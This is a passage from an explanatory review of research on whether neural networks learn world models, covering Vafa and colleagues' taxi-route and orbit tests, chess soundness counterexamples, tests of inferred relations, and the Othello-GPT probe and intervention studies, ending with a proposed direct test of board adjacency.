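Finally, the families in the mosaic experiments exist only in the prompts. The experiments therefore show that models use relational structure described in the prompt, but not that a model uses a correspondence with real geography.

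## Testing whether behaviour follows one consistent structure

An experimenter can also look for structure in a network's answers, without reading its activations. Someone who gives directions from a map will suggest the same onward routes from a street corner however you got there, while someone who has memorised separate trips might not. Inconsistent answers can therefore be evidence that a network doesn't work from a single map, even if each answer looks reasonable by itself.

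### Merging sequences and telling them apart

*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) turns this idea into a test for domains with finitely many states. The rules of the domain must determine which moves are legal in each state and which state each move leads to, as they do for street maps and board games. The network learns to predict the next move from sequences of moves alone, while the experimenter knows the rules.

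Suppose a town has eight intersections in two rows. Numbers 1 to 4 run from west to east, and 5 to 8 lie directly south of them. A car starts at 1 and drives one block at a time. Going east then south leads to 6, and so does going south then east, so a network that tracks the car's position should allow the same continuations after both sequences.

Intersections 2 and 3 are different places, but the car can go west, east or south from either, so testing only the next move can't show whether the network distinguishes them. The experimenter has to test two moves, because the car can go east twice from 2, but from 3 the second move would take it off the grid.

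The Myhill–Nerode theorem, a classic result about formal languages, guarantees that for any two states of an automaton with no redundant states, some continuation is legal from one and illegal from the other. Vafa and colleagues define the *boundary* between two states as the continuations that are legal from the first and become illegal from the second only at the last move. For continuations of up to three moves, the boundary between 2 and 3 consists of east–east, east–south–east and south–east–east.

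They use it to define three scores:

- **Distinction recall** is the share of the true boundary that the network allows after a sequence ending in the first state and rejects after one ending in the second.
- **Distinction precision** is the share of the network's own boundary that really does separate the two states.
- **Compression precision** uses two sequences that end in the same state, where the true boundary is empty. The network scores 1 if it allows the same continuations after both, and 0 if any continuation separates them.

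Suppose a network correctly separates 2 from 3 by east–east but allows the other two continuations from both. Its recall is 1/3. If it also allows west–south from 2 but not from 3, although west–south is legal from both, its own boundary has two members. Only one of them is correct, so its precision is 1/2.

A network that predicted legal next moves perfectly after every possible sequence would pass all these tests, but a nearly perfect one can still fail badly. Vafa and colleagues show this with a version of Connect-4 in which players drop discs into seven columns until the board is full. A program that always gives each column a probability of 1/7 uses no information about the board. If the columns are 1,000 discs high, it still predicts a legal move in more than 99% of states, because columns are rarely full, but its distinction recall is zero.

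### Taxi routes in Manhattan

Vafa and colleagues trained transformers, the type of network behind most language models, on directions for taxi rides in Manhattan. Each sequence gave an origin and a destination, followed by turns such as "north" or "east". The map had 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. They trained one network on shortest routes, another on shortest routes on maps with street lengths altered to imitate traffic, and a third on random walks.

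All three networks gave a valid route for at least 96% of new pairs of origin and destination. The network trained on shortest routes found the shortest route in 97% of cases. A linear probe could also decode the car's current intersection from each network's last layer.

| Score | Shortest routes | Routes with traffic | Random walks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal next turns | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Probe finds the intersection | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.99 |
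| Compression precision | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| Distinction precision | 0.35 | 0.37 | 0.99 |
| Distinction recall | 0.20 | 0.24 | 1.00 |
| Valid routes, no detours | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| Valid routes, 1% detours | 0.69 | 0.52 | 0.99 |
| Valid routes, 10% detours | 0.08 | 0.03 | 1.00 |

The network trained on random walks distinguished different states almost perfectly, but it treated two sequences with the same endpoint differently half the time. When the test compared only single next moves, the network's compression score (how often it treats such sequences alike) was 100%, because the inconsistency appeared only in longer continuations.

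To create the detours, the researchers swapped each turn for a random legal one with the stated probability, always leaving some way to reach the destination. The training routes for the first network averaged about 40 tokens, so a 1% chance per turn would put a detour in roughly a third of routes. The share of valid routes fell by almost that much, which suggests that nearly every detour led to an invalid route. The third network performed well until detours became very common, and still completed 74% of routes when the researchers replaced three turns in four. In MIT's *Despite its impressive output, generative AI doesn’t have a coherent understanding*, Vafa suggests this is because random sequences show a network all the possible moves, including bad ones that an expert would never make.

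This also complicates the low scores of the other two networks. A network trained on shortest routes should give a legal turn in the wrong direction a very low probability. Vafa and colleagues counted a continuation as allowed only if every move in it had a probability above 1%, so some legal turns may have been excluded because they were inefficient. This could lower the networks' distinction recall. It explains poor compression less well, since the best way from an intersection to a destination doesn't depend on how the car got there. However, the sequences in the compression test came from random walks, which these two networks were not trained on. The score of 0.50 for the third network is therefore the clearest evidence of inconsistency.

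The researchers also tried to draw the map implied by each network's routes. Their algorithm used real streets wherever it could and added a false one only when a route required it. The maps contained streets with impossible orientations and others that would have to pass above neighbouring streets. As a control, they added random errors to correct routes at the same rate as the network's errors. The map drawn from these routes was much closer to the real one, so the network's errors are unlikely to be occasional random errors in a system with the right map.

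They found similar inconsistency in language models that solved seating puzzles with three people. GPT-4 solved every puzzle when the clues determined the full arrangement. But its compression score was 0.21, so it often judged a new clue possible after one set of clues and impossible after an equivalent set. The eight models date from 2024 or earlier, so the scores are a poor guide to current models.

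### Learning a new task from a few examples

The taxi experiment tests a network on the task it was trained for. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa, Chang and colleagues instead train a network further on a small amount of data from a new task and examine how it generalises. They call this an *inductive-bias probe*, although, unlike an ordinary probe, it doesn't read activations.

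In the eight-intersection town, the experimenter would label each intersection 0 or 1 at random, train the network on a few labelled sequences, and have it label new ones. She would repeat this with many random labellings. If the network generalises from position, two new sequences that end at the same intersection should always get the same label, and two that end at different intersections should get different labels about half the time. Both checks are necessary because a network that gives every sequence the same label passes the first and fails the second.

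In the main experiment, a transformer with 109 million parameters learned to predict the positions of planets in ten million simulated sequences, each from a different solar system. Its predictions for new systems had an R² above 0.9999. In Newtonian mechanics, the state of such a system consists of masses, relative positions and relative velocities. The researchers made 100 small datasets whose labels were linear functions of this state, and trained a copy of the network on each. The copies often gave similar answers for very different states and different answers for similar states.

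They then trained the network to predict the gravitational force on a planet, which by Newton's law is

F = G m₁m₂ / r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and the sun, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. To find out which law the network's predictions followed, they used symbolic regression, a search for a formula that fits a set of numbers. Five samples of solar systems produced five different formulas. In one, the force was proportional to cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), which doesn't depend on distance at all. The same procedure recovered Newton's law from every sample when the predictions came from a model that had the true state as its input.

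The simulated planets were so light that their masses hardly affected their orbits, so no network could have worked out the masses from the positions. This could have made the task impossible, but Vafa and colleagues also gave the network two known forces from each trajectory, which left only the distance to account for, and it still failed. It also failed in another version, where they trained it on pairs of bodies with similar masses.

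The result is strong evidence that the network doesn't generalise according to Newton's laws. It is weaker evidence that the network has no coherent structure, because an orbit can be described coherently in other ways. Kepler's ellipses, for example, predicted planetary positions very well decades before Newton, without any reference to forces. Vafa and colleagues acknowledge that an experimenter has to specify the structure she is testing for.

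One alternative is that networks group states by which moves are legal next. In a simpler experiment, an agent moved along a line of up to five positions by stepping left, stepping right or staying put. On the five-position line, the three middle positions allow the same moves, as intersections 2 and 3 do. The networks' top predictions on this line were always legal, but this shows little, since staying put is legal everywhere. On the inductive-bias probe, where 1 is perfect and 0 uninformative, the transformer scored 0.48 for treating the same position alike and 0.68 for distinguishing different ones. All the networks tended to treat states with the same legal moves as more alike than other states, both on the line and in the board game Othello.

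### Searching for sequences that break a chess model

The 2024 scores depend on the 1% threshold, which Balogh and Jelasity criticise as arbitrary in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026). They test a simpler property that needs no threshold. A model is *sound* if, after every legal sequence of moves, the move it outputs is also legal. It doesn't have to be able to output every legal move. A single counterexample shows that a model is unsound, so they search for one.

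They trained 24 chess models on six sets of games, using four training methods. An opponent playing white makes only legal moves and tries to provoke an illegal reply. The most effective opponent picks the legal move after which the model gives the highest probability to an illegal move. The table shows the share of games in which each opponent succeeded, for two models trained to predict the next token. The last column gives results for the model trained on human games when play opens with 60 random legal moves.

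| How white chooses its moves | 10 million random games | 16 million human games | Human games, random opening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most likely illegal reply | 0.97 | 0.38–0.39 | 0.86 |
| Random legal move | 0.67 | 0.11 | 0.50 |
| Legal move the model finds least likely | 0.52 | 0.07 | 0.37 |
| Largest error in the decoded board | 0.54 | 0.06 | 0.25 |
| The model's own preferred legal move | 0.17 | 0.29 | 0.35 |

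None of the 24 models was sound. Models trained on the largest sets of games chose legal moves at least 99.75% of the time on ordinary test games, but an opponent could still lead them into illegal ones. The model trained on human games seemed safer than the one trained on random games until Balogh and Jelasity started it from unusual positions. They think it had learned to steer games back towards familiar positions instead of learning the rules.

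Many models also suddenly began to fail once a game exceeded 150 moves, the length of the longest games in their training data. Balogh and Jelasity take this as a sign that the models don't use a representation of the board that is independent of the game's length. The failures may instead come from the models' GPT-2 design. GPT-2 networks learn a separate vector for each position in a sequence, and training never adjusts the vectors for positions it doesn't reach.

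Their results on decoded boards are relevant to feature-presence tests. They trained a linear probe to read the piece on each square from the model's last layer, then had an opponent choose moves that made the probe's errors as large as possible. If the model relied on the decoded board, this should have led it into illegal moves. In all three columns of the table, this opponent was less effective than one that chose moves at random. Training the model and the probe together barely improved soundness.

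Most of the illegal moves this opponent provoked were also illegal on the decoded board. For the model trained on ten million random games, only 14% would have been legal on that board. In the other 86%, the activation contained enough information about the board to rule the move out, but the model still made it.

Balogh and Jelasity conclude that the decoded board has little causal connection with the chosen move. They also found that the change to an activation that would improve the decoded board is nearly at right angles to the change that would improve the predicted move. This adds little evidence, because unrelated directions in 768 dimensions are nearly at right angles anyway. A larger limitation is that their probes read the last layer, where the model has almost finished choosing its move. The model could have used the board in earlier layers, and the board could still be decodable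 from the last layer without affecting the final step. Intervening on the middle layers would better test whether the model uses the board.

### Facts that follow from a rule

A network can also show that it has learned a structure by getting facts right that it wasn't trained on. If it learns that Mary is Tom's parent, it should work out that Tom is Mary's child. Detkov and Thomson (2026), in *Do World Models Learn Global Understanding?*, tested several rules of this kind. The facts they held out all followed from the training facts and the rule, so a network that had learned the rule could infer them all.

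The controlled experiments used invented worlds of 1,024 states, with actions that lead from one state to another. They compared two training formats based on the same paths. In *next-state training*, the network receives each state along the path before predicting the next. In *compositional training*, it receives only the starting state and the actions, so it has to combine the actions to predict the result. The networks fit the training facts in both formats.

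With next-state training, accuracy on the held-out facts was better than chance only for the trivial rule that two actions are identical. Larger networks, larger worlds and longer training didn't help with the inverse rule. With compositional training on paths of two steps, accuracy averaged 96% for inverses, compositions and actions that can be done in either order. Results were similar for transformers and other types of network.

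Detkov and Thomson then trained language models with 270 million to 4 billion parameters on facts about 512 renamed people from Wikidata, a public database. The next-state version used sentences like "Dana's parent is Ines, whose parent is Vera", and the compositional version used "Dana's parent's parent is Vera". The table shows which rules the compositionally trained models extended to facts they hadn't been trained on.

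| Rule | Example | Invented worlds | Language models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inverse | If B comes right after A, A comes right before B | Yes | 45% |
| Composition | A parent's parent is a grandparent | Yes | 73% |
| Order doesn't matter | Forward then right ends where right then forward does | Yes | Not tested |
| Converse | If Mary is Tom's parent, Tom is Mary's child | Only with little branching | No |
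| Periodicity | Four quarter turns lead back to the start | No | Not tested |

The next-state sentences gave an average accuracy of 1% on inverse and composition. The 73% for composition may partly reflect a shortcut, because the training text could include "Dana's parent's parent is Vera" when the held-out fact was that Vera is Dana's grandparent. The model then only had to learn that "parent's parent" means "grandparent". In an invented world, removing the equivalent sentences lowered accuracy from 92% to 50%, so the shortcut explains some of the accuracy but not all of it.

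Siblings probably cause the failure on converses. If every parent has one child, going from a child to its parent and back always returns to the same child, so the relation is an inverse. In an invented family tree with one child per parent, accuracy was 99%. It fell to 63% when each parent had a 10% chance of a second child, and to 3% or less when the chance was 75% or more. A network may therefore learn that "child" reverses "parent" only when following one relation and then the other always leads back to the same person.

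Some facts can be inferred only after others have been. Detkov and Thomson define a fact's *proof depth* as the number of rounds of inference needed to reach it. In a world where the order of two actions doesn't matter, a transformer trained on two-step paths got 95% of the facts right at depth one, 49% at depth two and 15% at depth three. Training on four-step paths raised accuracy at depth two to 95%. A test limited to a rule's immediate consequences can therefore overstate how well a network has learned the rule.

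These experiments provide positive evidence of structure, which the taxi and chess tests can't easily do. A network that stored each fact separately couldn't supply the missing ones. But the evidence applies to particular rules and training formats. The same network can learn one rule but not another, and whether it learns a rule at all can depend on how the training data present the same paths.

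### Whether behaviour is the right criterion

Kenneth Li and colleagues object to using behaviour as the criterion for a world model. Their tic-tac-toe program, which only looks up moves in a table, would get perfect scores for compression and distinction. They add that people who argue about world models want to know how a system works, and often whether it will keep performing well on inputs unlike those in the test.

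Vafa and colleagues (2025) point out that several different descriptions of the state may be decodable from the same activations, so an ordinary probe can't show which one the network uses. The probe's score also depends on how the experimenter writes the state down. The inductive-bias probe avoids this dependence because the experimenter only has to specify whether two inputs have the same state.

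The lookup table is a less serious problem in larger domains. Tic-tac-toe has at most 362,880 complete orders of nine moves, which a computer can easily store, but there are far too many routes of up to 100 turns through Manhattan to store. A network that treated new routes to the same place alike would need some mechanism for merging them, and that mechanism would have much of the structure of a map.

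If a system behaves perfectly, even if it is a lookup table, two sequences that lead to different states must leave it in different internal conditions, because some continuation is legal after only one of them. Some function therefore always maps the system's internal conditions to the states of the domain. For the table, this function is as complicated as the table. Kenneth Li and colleagues exclude such cases by requiring a simple readout, for the same reason that Newman's objection requires limits on the mapping. Their disagreement with behavioural tests is partly about whether a structure should count if only a very complicated function can recover it.

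Incoherent behaviour is evidence against a claim that a network uses a world model, even if good behaviour doesn't prove that it has one. If a chess model always chose its moves using the rules and an accurate representation of the board, no legal sequence could make it play an illegal move. Balogh and Jelasity's counterexamples show that the model doesn't always choose its moves this way, regardless of what a probe can decode. It may still represent the board and sometimes use that representation.

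Kenneth Li and colleagues suspect that many networks combine a world model with miscellaneous heuristics, and they treat an approximate match as evidence of a world model that explains only part of the behaviour. This claim is harder to refute than a claim of soundness, because it is compatible with some errors. To keep it testable, its defenders should specify when the network relies on the world model and how many errors they expect in those cases. The comparison with randomly corrupted taxi routes can help distinguish a network that occasionally misapplies the right map from one whose errors imply a different map.

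## Judging the evidence from board-game models

Much of the debate about world models relies on evidence from a small network that predicts moves in the board game Othello. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), an overview, still calls it the best-known case. Othello is useful for this research because the experimenter knows the exact state of the board after every move.

Two players take turns placing black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a horizontal, vertical or diagonal line between the new disc and another of the player's own. The trapped discs then change colour. The rules therefore depend on which squares are next to each other along a line, so a representation of the board would have to preserve that structure.

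### Othello-GPT and its 64 probes

In *Emergent World Representations*, Kenneth Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained Othello-GPT, a transformer with eight layers and 512 units per layer, on lists of Othello moves. Each of the 60 playable squares had its own token, such as "E3"; the four central squares are full from the start. The network received no board, no rules and no information about which squares are neighbours.

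The main version learned from 20 million games of random legal moves. On new games, its top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% for an untrained network. To check that it hadn't memorised games, Li and colleagues trained another version without any game that opened with C5, one of the four possible first moves. That version made illegal predictions only 0.02% of the time. A version trained on a much smaller set of championship games made them 5.17% of the time.

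Li and colleagues then trained 64 probes on each layer, one for each square, to classify the square as black, white or empty. The error rate of the linear probes never fell below 20%. Probes with a hidden layer reached 1.7%, but on an untrained network they never did better than 25%. Li and colleagues concluded that the network represents the board, but not linearly.

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that the linear probes had failed because of their labels. Othello-GPT predicts moves for both players, and a disc's significance depends on whose turn it is. When Nanda and colleagues labelled each square "mine", "yours" or "empty" relative to the player to move, the error rate of linear probes fell from about 25% to 0.4% at the best layer.

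Whether a linear probe succeeds can depend on how the discs are labelled. Suppose that one unit is +1 when a square holds the current player's disc and −1 when it holds the opponent's. A black disc then gives +1 on black's turns and −1 on white's, so no weight on this unit can identify black discs on both players' turns. The probe would have to multiply the unit by another that records whose turn it is, which a probe with a hidden layer can do but a linear probe can't.

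The cognitive scientist Melanie Mitchell writes in *LLMs and World Models, Part 2* that the original result did not impress her, because a powerful non-linear probe could have worked out the board from a compressed list of moves. The linear result changed her mind, especially after she and collaborators tried to disprove it and failed.

An accuracy above 99% needs to be compared with a baseline, because many discs never change colour. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) used a baseline in which no disc is ever flipped, and the linear probe for "mine" and "yours" recovered 92% of the possible improvement over it. So the activations contain both a record of which squares players have used and the results of the flips, which are the difficult part of the board to compute.

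### Features of squares and relations between squares

Each of the 64 probes reads the state of one named square, and its score doesn't depend on where that square is. If the board's squares were rearranged at random, so that A1 sat between F6 and C2, but each kept its name and disc, every probe would get the same score as before. The probes therefore establish 64 features, but none shows that the network represents which squares are adjacent or lie on a line. A one-hot code, with one unit for each combination of a square and a state, would also pass all 64 tests.

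Othello-GPT also comes close to meeting Kenneth Li, Viégas and Wattenberg's 2025 definition of a world model, which likewise requires no relation among the squares. A linear readout recovers the board, the board isn't a linear function of the moves, and interventions show that the model's output depends on the represented board.

The high scores are indirect evidence about relations. To register that a disc at D4 has changed colour, the network must respond to the discs on either side of it along some line, so its processing must largely follow the lines of the board. But the connections between layers could follow those lines even if the activations for neighbouring squares had no special relation to each other.

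### Editing the board

Interventions give better evidence about lines. Li and colleagues chose a square and adjusted the activations at the latest move, from a middle layer onwards, until the probe's output for that square changed to a different state. They then compared the network's top predictions with the legal moves on the edited board, counting the legal moves missing from the predictions and the illegal moves among them.

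| Edit | Average errors without the edit | Average errors with it |
|---|---|---|
| Non-linear, boards that legal play can reach | 2.68 | 0.12 |
| Non-linear, boards that it can't reach | 2.59 | 0.06 |
| Linear, changing a disc's owner | 2.72 | 0.10 |
| Linear, removing a disc | 2.73 | 0.02 |

The last two rows are from Nanda and colleagues, who added the probe's direction for the new state to the activations at every layer.

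Suppose that D4 is mine, E4 and F4 are yours, and C4 and G4 are empty. I may play at G4, because my new disc and the one at D4 would trap your two discs between them. If the experimenter changes D4 to "yours", G4 is no longer legal along this line, even though D4 is three squares away. Changing D5 would not affect this line. To predict the new set of legal moves, the network has to combine the edited square with the other squares on each line through it.

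Othello-GPT's predictions were right for a board that existed only in its edited activations, which is the equivalent of a rat finding food in a maze rebuilt to match its altered map. Othello-GPT therefore uses its representation of the squares, and does so in a way that reflects how they line up in rows, columns and diagonals.

The edits change the state of a square but not its relation to other squares, and they don't show what form the lines take inside the network. Let R be the relation "lies on a line with", and let S hold between two squares when the network combines their states to score a move. If S matches R, the network satisfies the general form of Shepard's criterion, regardless of the distances between its activations.

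Li and colleagues came closer to measuring S with *latent saliency maps*. For a predicted move, they edited each square in turn and recorded how much the move's probability fell. In the network trained on random games, the squares with large effects were exactly the ones that made the move legal. In the championship network, many other squares mattered too, as expected if the network had learned something about strategy. An experimenter could extend these maps to every move and square, and score the resulting table against the lines of the board.

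However, the network doesn't always seem to use the complete board. Nanda and colleagues found that, from about the thirtieth move, the legal moves could often be read from an earlier layer than the correct board. Most empty squares are legal late in the game, so simpler cues may be enough to predict legal moves. Yet editing the network's representation of the board still worked at this stage, with an average of 0.11 errors compared with 1.99 without the edits. Nanda and colleagues suggest that the network has several circuits for choosing moves, or that it computes an initial estimate and refines it using the board.

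### Looking for the layout of the board

To examine how the squares are arranged, Li and colleagues treated each probe's weights as a vector, reduced the vectors to three dimensions and drew lines between neighbouring squares. The probes for the trained networks formed a shape that somewhat resembled the board's grid. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), a philosophical paper, takes such plots as preliminary evidence that the internal structure mirrors the board, and notes that the network's directions could instead have been scattered at random.

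Probes on an untrained network also produced a grid, though a more jumbled one. Neighbouring squares tend to have related states, so probes trained to predict them may end up with related weights whatever the network has learned. The plots suggest that training improved the arrangement, but they don't measure by how much.

Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, also object that probes miss spatial relations and that plots can't quantify them. They trained seven language models on Othello, including GPT-2, T5, Mistral and Qwen2.5, and compared the models' internal states by aligning one model with another.

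Yuan and Søgaard gave two models the same partial game and took an activation from the last layer of each. They used Procrustes alignment on many such pairs to fit a linear map from one model's activations to the other's. In a second version, they fitted the map without specifying which activations came from the same game. After alignment, the average cosine similarity between matching activations ranged from 0.69 to 0.97, depending on the models, data and method. They regard this as considerably stronger evidence for a world model than the evidence from earlier probes.

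This test compares two models' representations of moments in games, not a model's representation of the squares with the board. Because a rotation preserves distances, a close match shows that the two models arrange those moments similarly. In that sense it tests structure, but it doesn't test whether either arrangement matches the layout of the board. Two models could match perfectly even if both represented the squares with a one-hot code.

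The match is less surprising because it was measured in the last layer. Given Lee and Kondor's theorem about models with identical outputs, models that predict similar moves should agree to some extent in that layer, even if their earlier layers differ.

The models also aligned without having learned the rules well. The alignment scores come from versions that Yuan and Søgaard trained on only 20,000 games, and on random games these versions made illegal predictions between 27% and 38% of the time. BART and Mistral had the highest alignment, 0.97, but each was wrong about a third of the time, so what they share isn't an accurate model of legal play.

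Yuan and Søgaard also report something closer to a test of adjacency. For a few positions, they found the square whose embedding was closest to that of the model's preferred move, and that square was next to the preferred move on the board. A random choice would be adjacent at most about one time in seven, so the same result for all 60 squares would be impressive. It would still need a comparison with static embeddings such as word2vec's. A new disc must go next to an existing one, so neighbouring squares may occur close together in the lists of moves, which might lead word2vec to place them together too.

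**Separating squares from states.** Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, address the problem most directly. They argue that a "bag of linear directions" can't capture relational structure, and replace the 64 separate probes with one that has a vector r for each square and a vector f for each of the three states. A linear map turns the activation into a matrix B, and the score for square s having state c is

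rₛᵀ B f_c.

This probe was 99% accurate with 52 dimensions for the squares and two for the states. It has 56,582 parameters, while the separate linear probes have 98,304. Edits based on it changed the predicted moves with almost no errors. When Lee and colleagues plotted the square vectors, they found a saddle shape, with the rows in order along one curve and the columns along another. They also compared the vectors with the squares' neighbours and with the gaps between rows and columns.

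The saving in parameters is weaker evidence than it seems. A linear probe gives each square three scores, but only the differences between them affect the prediction, so two would be enough. That change alone reduces the parameter count to 65,536. The remaining saving comes from using 52 dimensions for 64 squares, which is a mild constraint. Lee and colleagues also tried separate vectors for the eight rows and eight columns. When these vectors have eight dimensions each, they impose no constraint on the layout, because every square can still have its own dimension.

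The distances between the square vectors are also partly arbitrary, because applying an invertible matrix to the vectors can change the distances without changing any prediction, as long as B changes to compensate. The saddle may therefore depend partly on which of these equivalent solutions training reached. Measuring distances between the directions in the activation space itself would be safer. Lee and colleagues can already calculate these directions from their probe, and in its full-dimensional version the directions almost exactly match those of ordinary linear probes.

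Lee and colleagues suggest that such directions may be projections of a more structured representation. This is plausible, but a representation can separate squares from states without arranging the squares as they are on the board. Evidence for a board layout has to come from the geometry of the square representations, and the plots are a good reason to test for that layout more strictly.

### Many local rules

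Researchers have also studied how the network computes the board. Mitchell describes a 2024 analysis by student researchers, who concluded that Othello-GPT relies on a "bag of heuristics", or many independent rules about small parts of the board. For example, one neuron implements the rule that if a player has just played A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, then B4, C4 and D4 should move towards "yours". Individual rules are sometimes wrong and can contradict each other, but their combined effect is almost always correct.

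In *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025) searched systematically for such rules. For each neuron, they trained a decision tree, a short series of yes-or-no questions about the board, to predict how active the neuron would be. Under a typical rule, a neuron is active when one square is empty, the next along a diagonal is the opponent's, and the one after that is the player's own. Trees at most four questions deep explained more than 70% of the variance in activity for 913 of the 2,048 neurons in layer 5.

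To check that the network uses these neurons, Singh and colleagues chose two lines that could make the same move legal and switched off the neurons for the first. If those neurons detect that particular line, the network should give the move a lower probability when only the first line makes it legal, but not when only the second does.

| Squares outside the central 4 × 4 | Move depends on the first line | Move depends on the second line |
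|---|---|---|
| Average fall in the move's score (logit) | 1.85 | 0.68 |
| Probability falls below 10% of its original value | 34% of cases | 8% |
| Probability falls below 1% of its original value | 7.7% | 0.8% |

The effect is fairly specific to the line but usually incomplete. In about two-thirds of cases, the move kept more than a tenth of its probability even when it depended on the first line. Singh and colleagues conclude that other mechanisms also contribute, and mention evidence of circuits that track changes of ownership without such rules.

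A network could easily store the lines one by one. There are 960 lines that can make a move legal, counting every combination of a playable square, a direction and a number of trapped discs. That is less than half the number of neurons in a single layer.

Mitchell takes the local rules as evidence against a world model in the fuller sense, one that is causal, abstract and efficient to use. The interventions persuaded her that Othello-GPT's encoding of the board is causal, but she thinks nobody has shown that it is abstract or efficient. If the students are right, she writes, it is more like Ptolemy's epicycles than an orrery (a mechanical model of the solar system). It gives mostly accurate predictions, but can't easily be adapted to a new situation such as a ten-by-ten board.

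On the other reading, the rules explain how the network computes its representation of the board, so they aren't evidence that it lacks one. Singh and colleagues describe a network that first updates its model of the board and then uses that model to find legal moves, with rules at both stages. On this view, a world model must contain the state of the board, but the network doesn't have to compute that state by an elegant method.

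The two readings largely agree about the facts but use "world model" differently. Mitchell is right that accurate features don't imply a general understanding of the game. But her example of a larger board is hard to test, because Othello-GPT has no tokens for the extra squares and would fail whatever it had learned. Othello-GPT also can't replay the game one move at a time, as a person would. Nanda and colleagues point out that a transformer would need about as many layers as there are moves to do this, and Othello-GPT has eight. It had to learn some parallel shortcut, so finding local rules in it doesn't tell us much about what a network with another design would learn.

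Meeting Shepard's criterion depends mainly on whether the rules are connected. A complete list of lines contains the layout of the board, since anyone could use it to work out which squares are neighbours. But, as with the family links in the mosaic experiments, nothing makes the entries consistent with one another. The network could have a rule for trapping discs from left to right along a row but lack the rule for right to left.

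### One network with two games

If Othello-GPT's representation of the board were only a by-product of one set of rules, a network trained on two games might develop two unrelated representations. Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) tested this in *MetaOthello* with three variants of the game, training networks the same size as Othello-GPT on single variants and on pairs.

- In *NoMidFlip*, only the two outermost discs of a trapped line change colour.
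- In *DelFlank*, trapped discs disappear, and a move is legal if it is next to any of the player's own discs.
- *Iago* has the same rules as Othello, but with the tokens scrambled, so that the token for one square now stands for another.

The networks learned both games in each pair almost perfectly. In the network trained on Othello and NoMidFlip, the probe directions for the two games were nearly the same, with an average cosine of about 0.95. For Othello and DelFlank, the average was about 0.67, but a rotation raised it above 0.90 in most layers. Editing the board in one game with the other game's directions worked nearly as well as using its own. Each network evidently uses much of the same representation for both of its games.

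Some lists of moves are legal in both Othello and NoMidFlip but lead to different boards. Chawla and colleagues found a small circuit in the fourth and fifth layers that determines which game's rules the network follows for these lists. Before they intervened, 48% of the probability that the network assigned to moves legal in only one game went to Othello moves. Steering the circuit one way raised this to 68%, and steering it the other way lowered it to 1%.

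The most interesting result about structure comes from Iago. The directions for a given square in Othello and Iago were unrelated at first, with a cosine of 0.03, but a single rotation in each layer raised this to 0.98. Random vectors reached only 0.68 after the same procedure. Chawla and colleagues also fitted a rotation to whole activations. As long as they applied it before the last layer, the network could take a game of Othello as input and continue it with the correct moves in Iago.

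The relations among the squares are therefore nearly the same in both games, even though the tokens are different. Chawla and colleagues take this to show that the shared structure is abstract. The result does show that the arrangement doesn't depend on which token stands for which square. But it compares the network's representations of the two games with each other, not with the board's geometry. If all the directions were at right angles in both games, some rotation would match them perfectly, even though neither set would contain information about which squares are neighbours. A more specific control would keep the real directions and shuffle which square each one belongs to. If the directions were perpendicular, shuffling wouldn't change the score.

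### A direct test of adjacency

The table applies each step to Othello-GPT and its successors.

| Step | What researchers tested | What they found | What remains to be tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing relations and mappings | Black and white, or "mine" and "yours", with linear and non-linear probes | The labels determine whether a linear probe works | A relation between squares, specified in advance |
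| Decoding features | 64 squares | At best 0.4% error with linear probes | Little, for this game |
| Comparing distances | Plots of probe weights; Lee and colleagues' square vectors; one model or game against another | Grid-like plots; close matches between models and between games | Distances in activation space against the board, with shuffled squares |
| Separating the board from patterns in the move lists | Untrained networks; a board without flips | Probes on trained networks do much better | Static embeddings of the moves |
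| Intervening | Editing squares; switching off neurons for one line | Predictions follow the edited board; damage falls mainly on that line | Changing how squares are related without changing their states |
| Checking behaviour | Legal moves in new games | At least 99.9% legal after training on random games | Lines that never occur in training |

To test adjacency directly, an experimenter first needs one vector for each square. Probe weights are a poor choice, because they also reflect correlations between squares. She could instead work in the other direction and predict the activation h from the whole board,

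h ≈ b + Σ xₛvₛ + Σ eₛuₛ,

where both sums run over the squares. Here xₛ is 1 if square s is mine, −1 if it is yours and 0 if it is empty, while eₛ is 1 only if the square is empty. The vector vₛ then estimates how the activation changes with the owner of the disc on s when the other squares stay the same.

The board has 2,016 pairs of squares, of which 210 are adjacent, counting diagonals. A researcher would compute the distance between the vectors for each pair, then the rank correlation between these distances and the number of steps between the squares on the board. Corners and edges have a lot in common, partly because they tend to fill up late, and this could produce a correlation even if the network doesn't represent which squares are neighbours. To obtain a null distribution, she should therefore shuffle squares only within the same ring around the centre. She would repeat the procedure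 on an untrained network and on static embeddings of the moves.

A second network would make the result much more convincing. The experimenter could train it on Othello played on a cylinder, where column A is next to column H and lines continue across the join. This changes which squares are neighbours while keeping the same squares and tokens. If the vectors follow adjacency, those for columns A and H should be close together in the cylinder network and far apart in the ordinary one. The experimenter could also train static embeddings on the cylinder games to measure how much of this change the order of the moves can explain.

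A negative result would be compatible with a network that stores each line separately, so she also needs to test whether the network has learned a general relation. She could remove from the training data every game in which a player could have moved to A1 by trapping discs along the diagonal. This includes games in which nobody made the move, because the network would learn from them to give it no probability. After training, she would present positions in which A1 is legal only because of that diagonal. A network with a separate rule for each line would have had no opportunity to learn this one, so a network that still predicted A1 would have inferred the line from the way the other squares are related.
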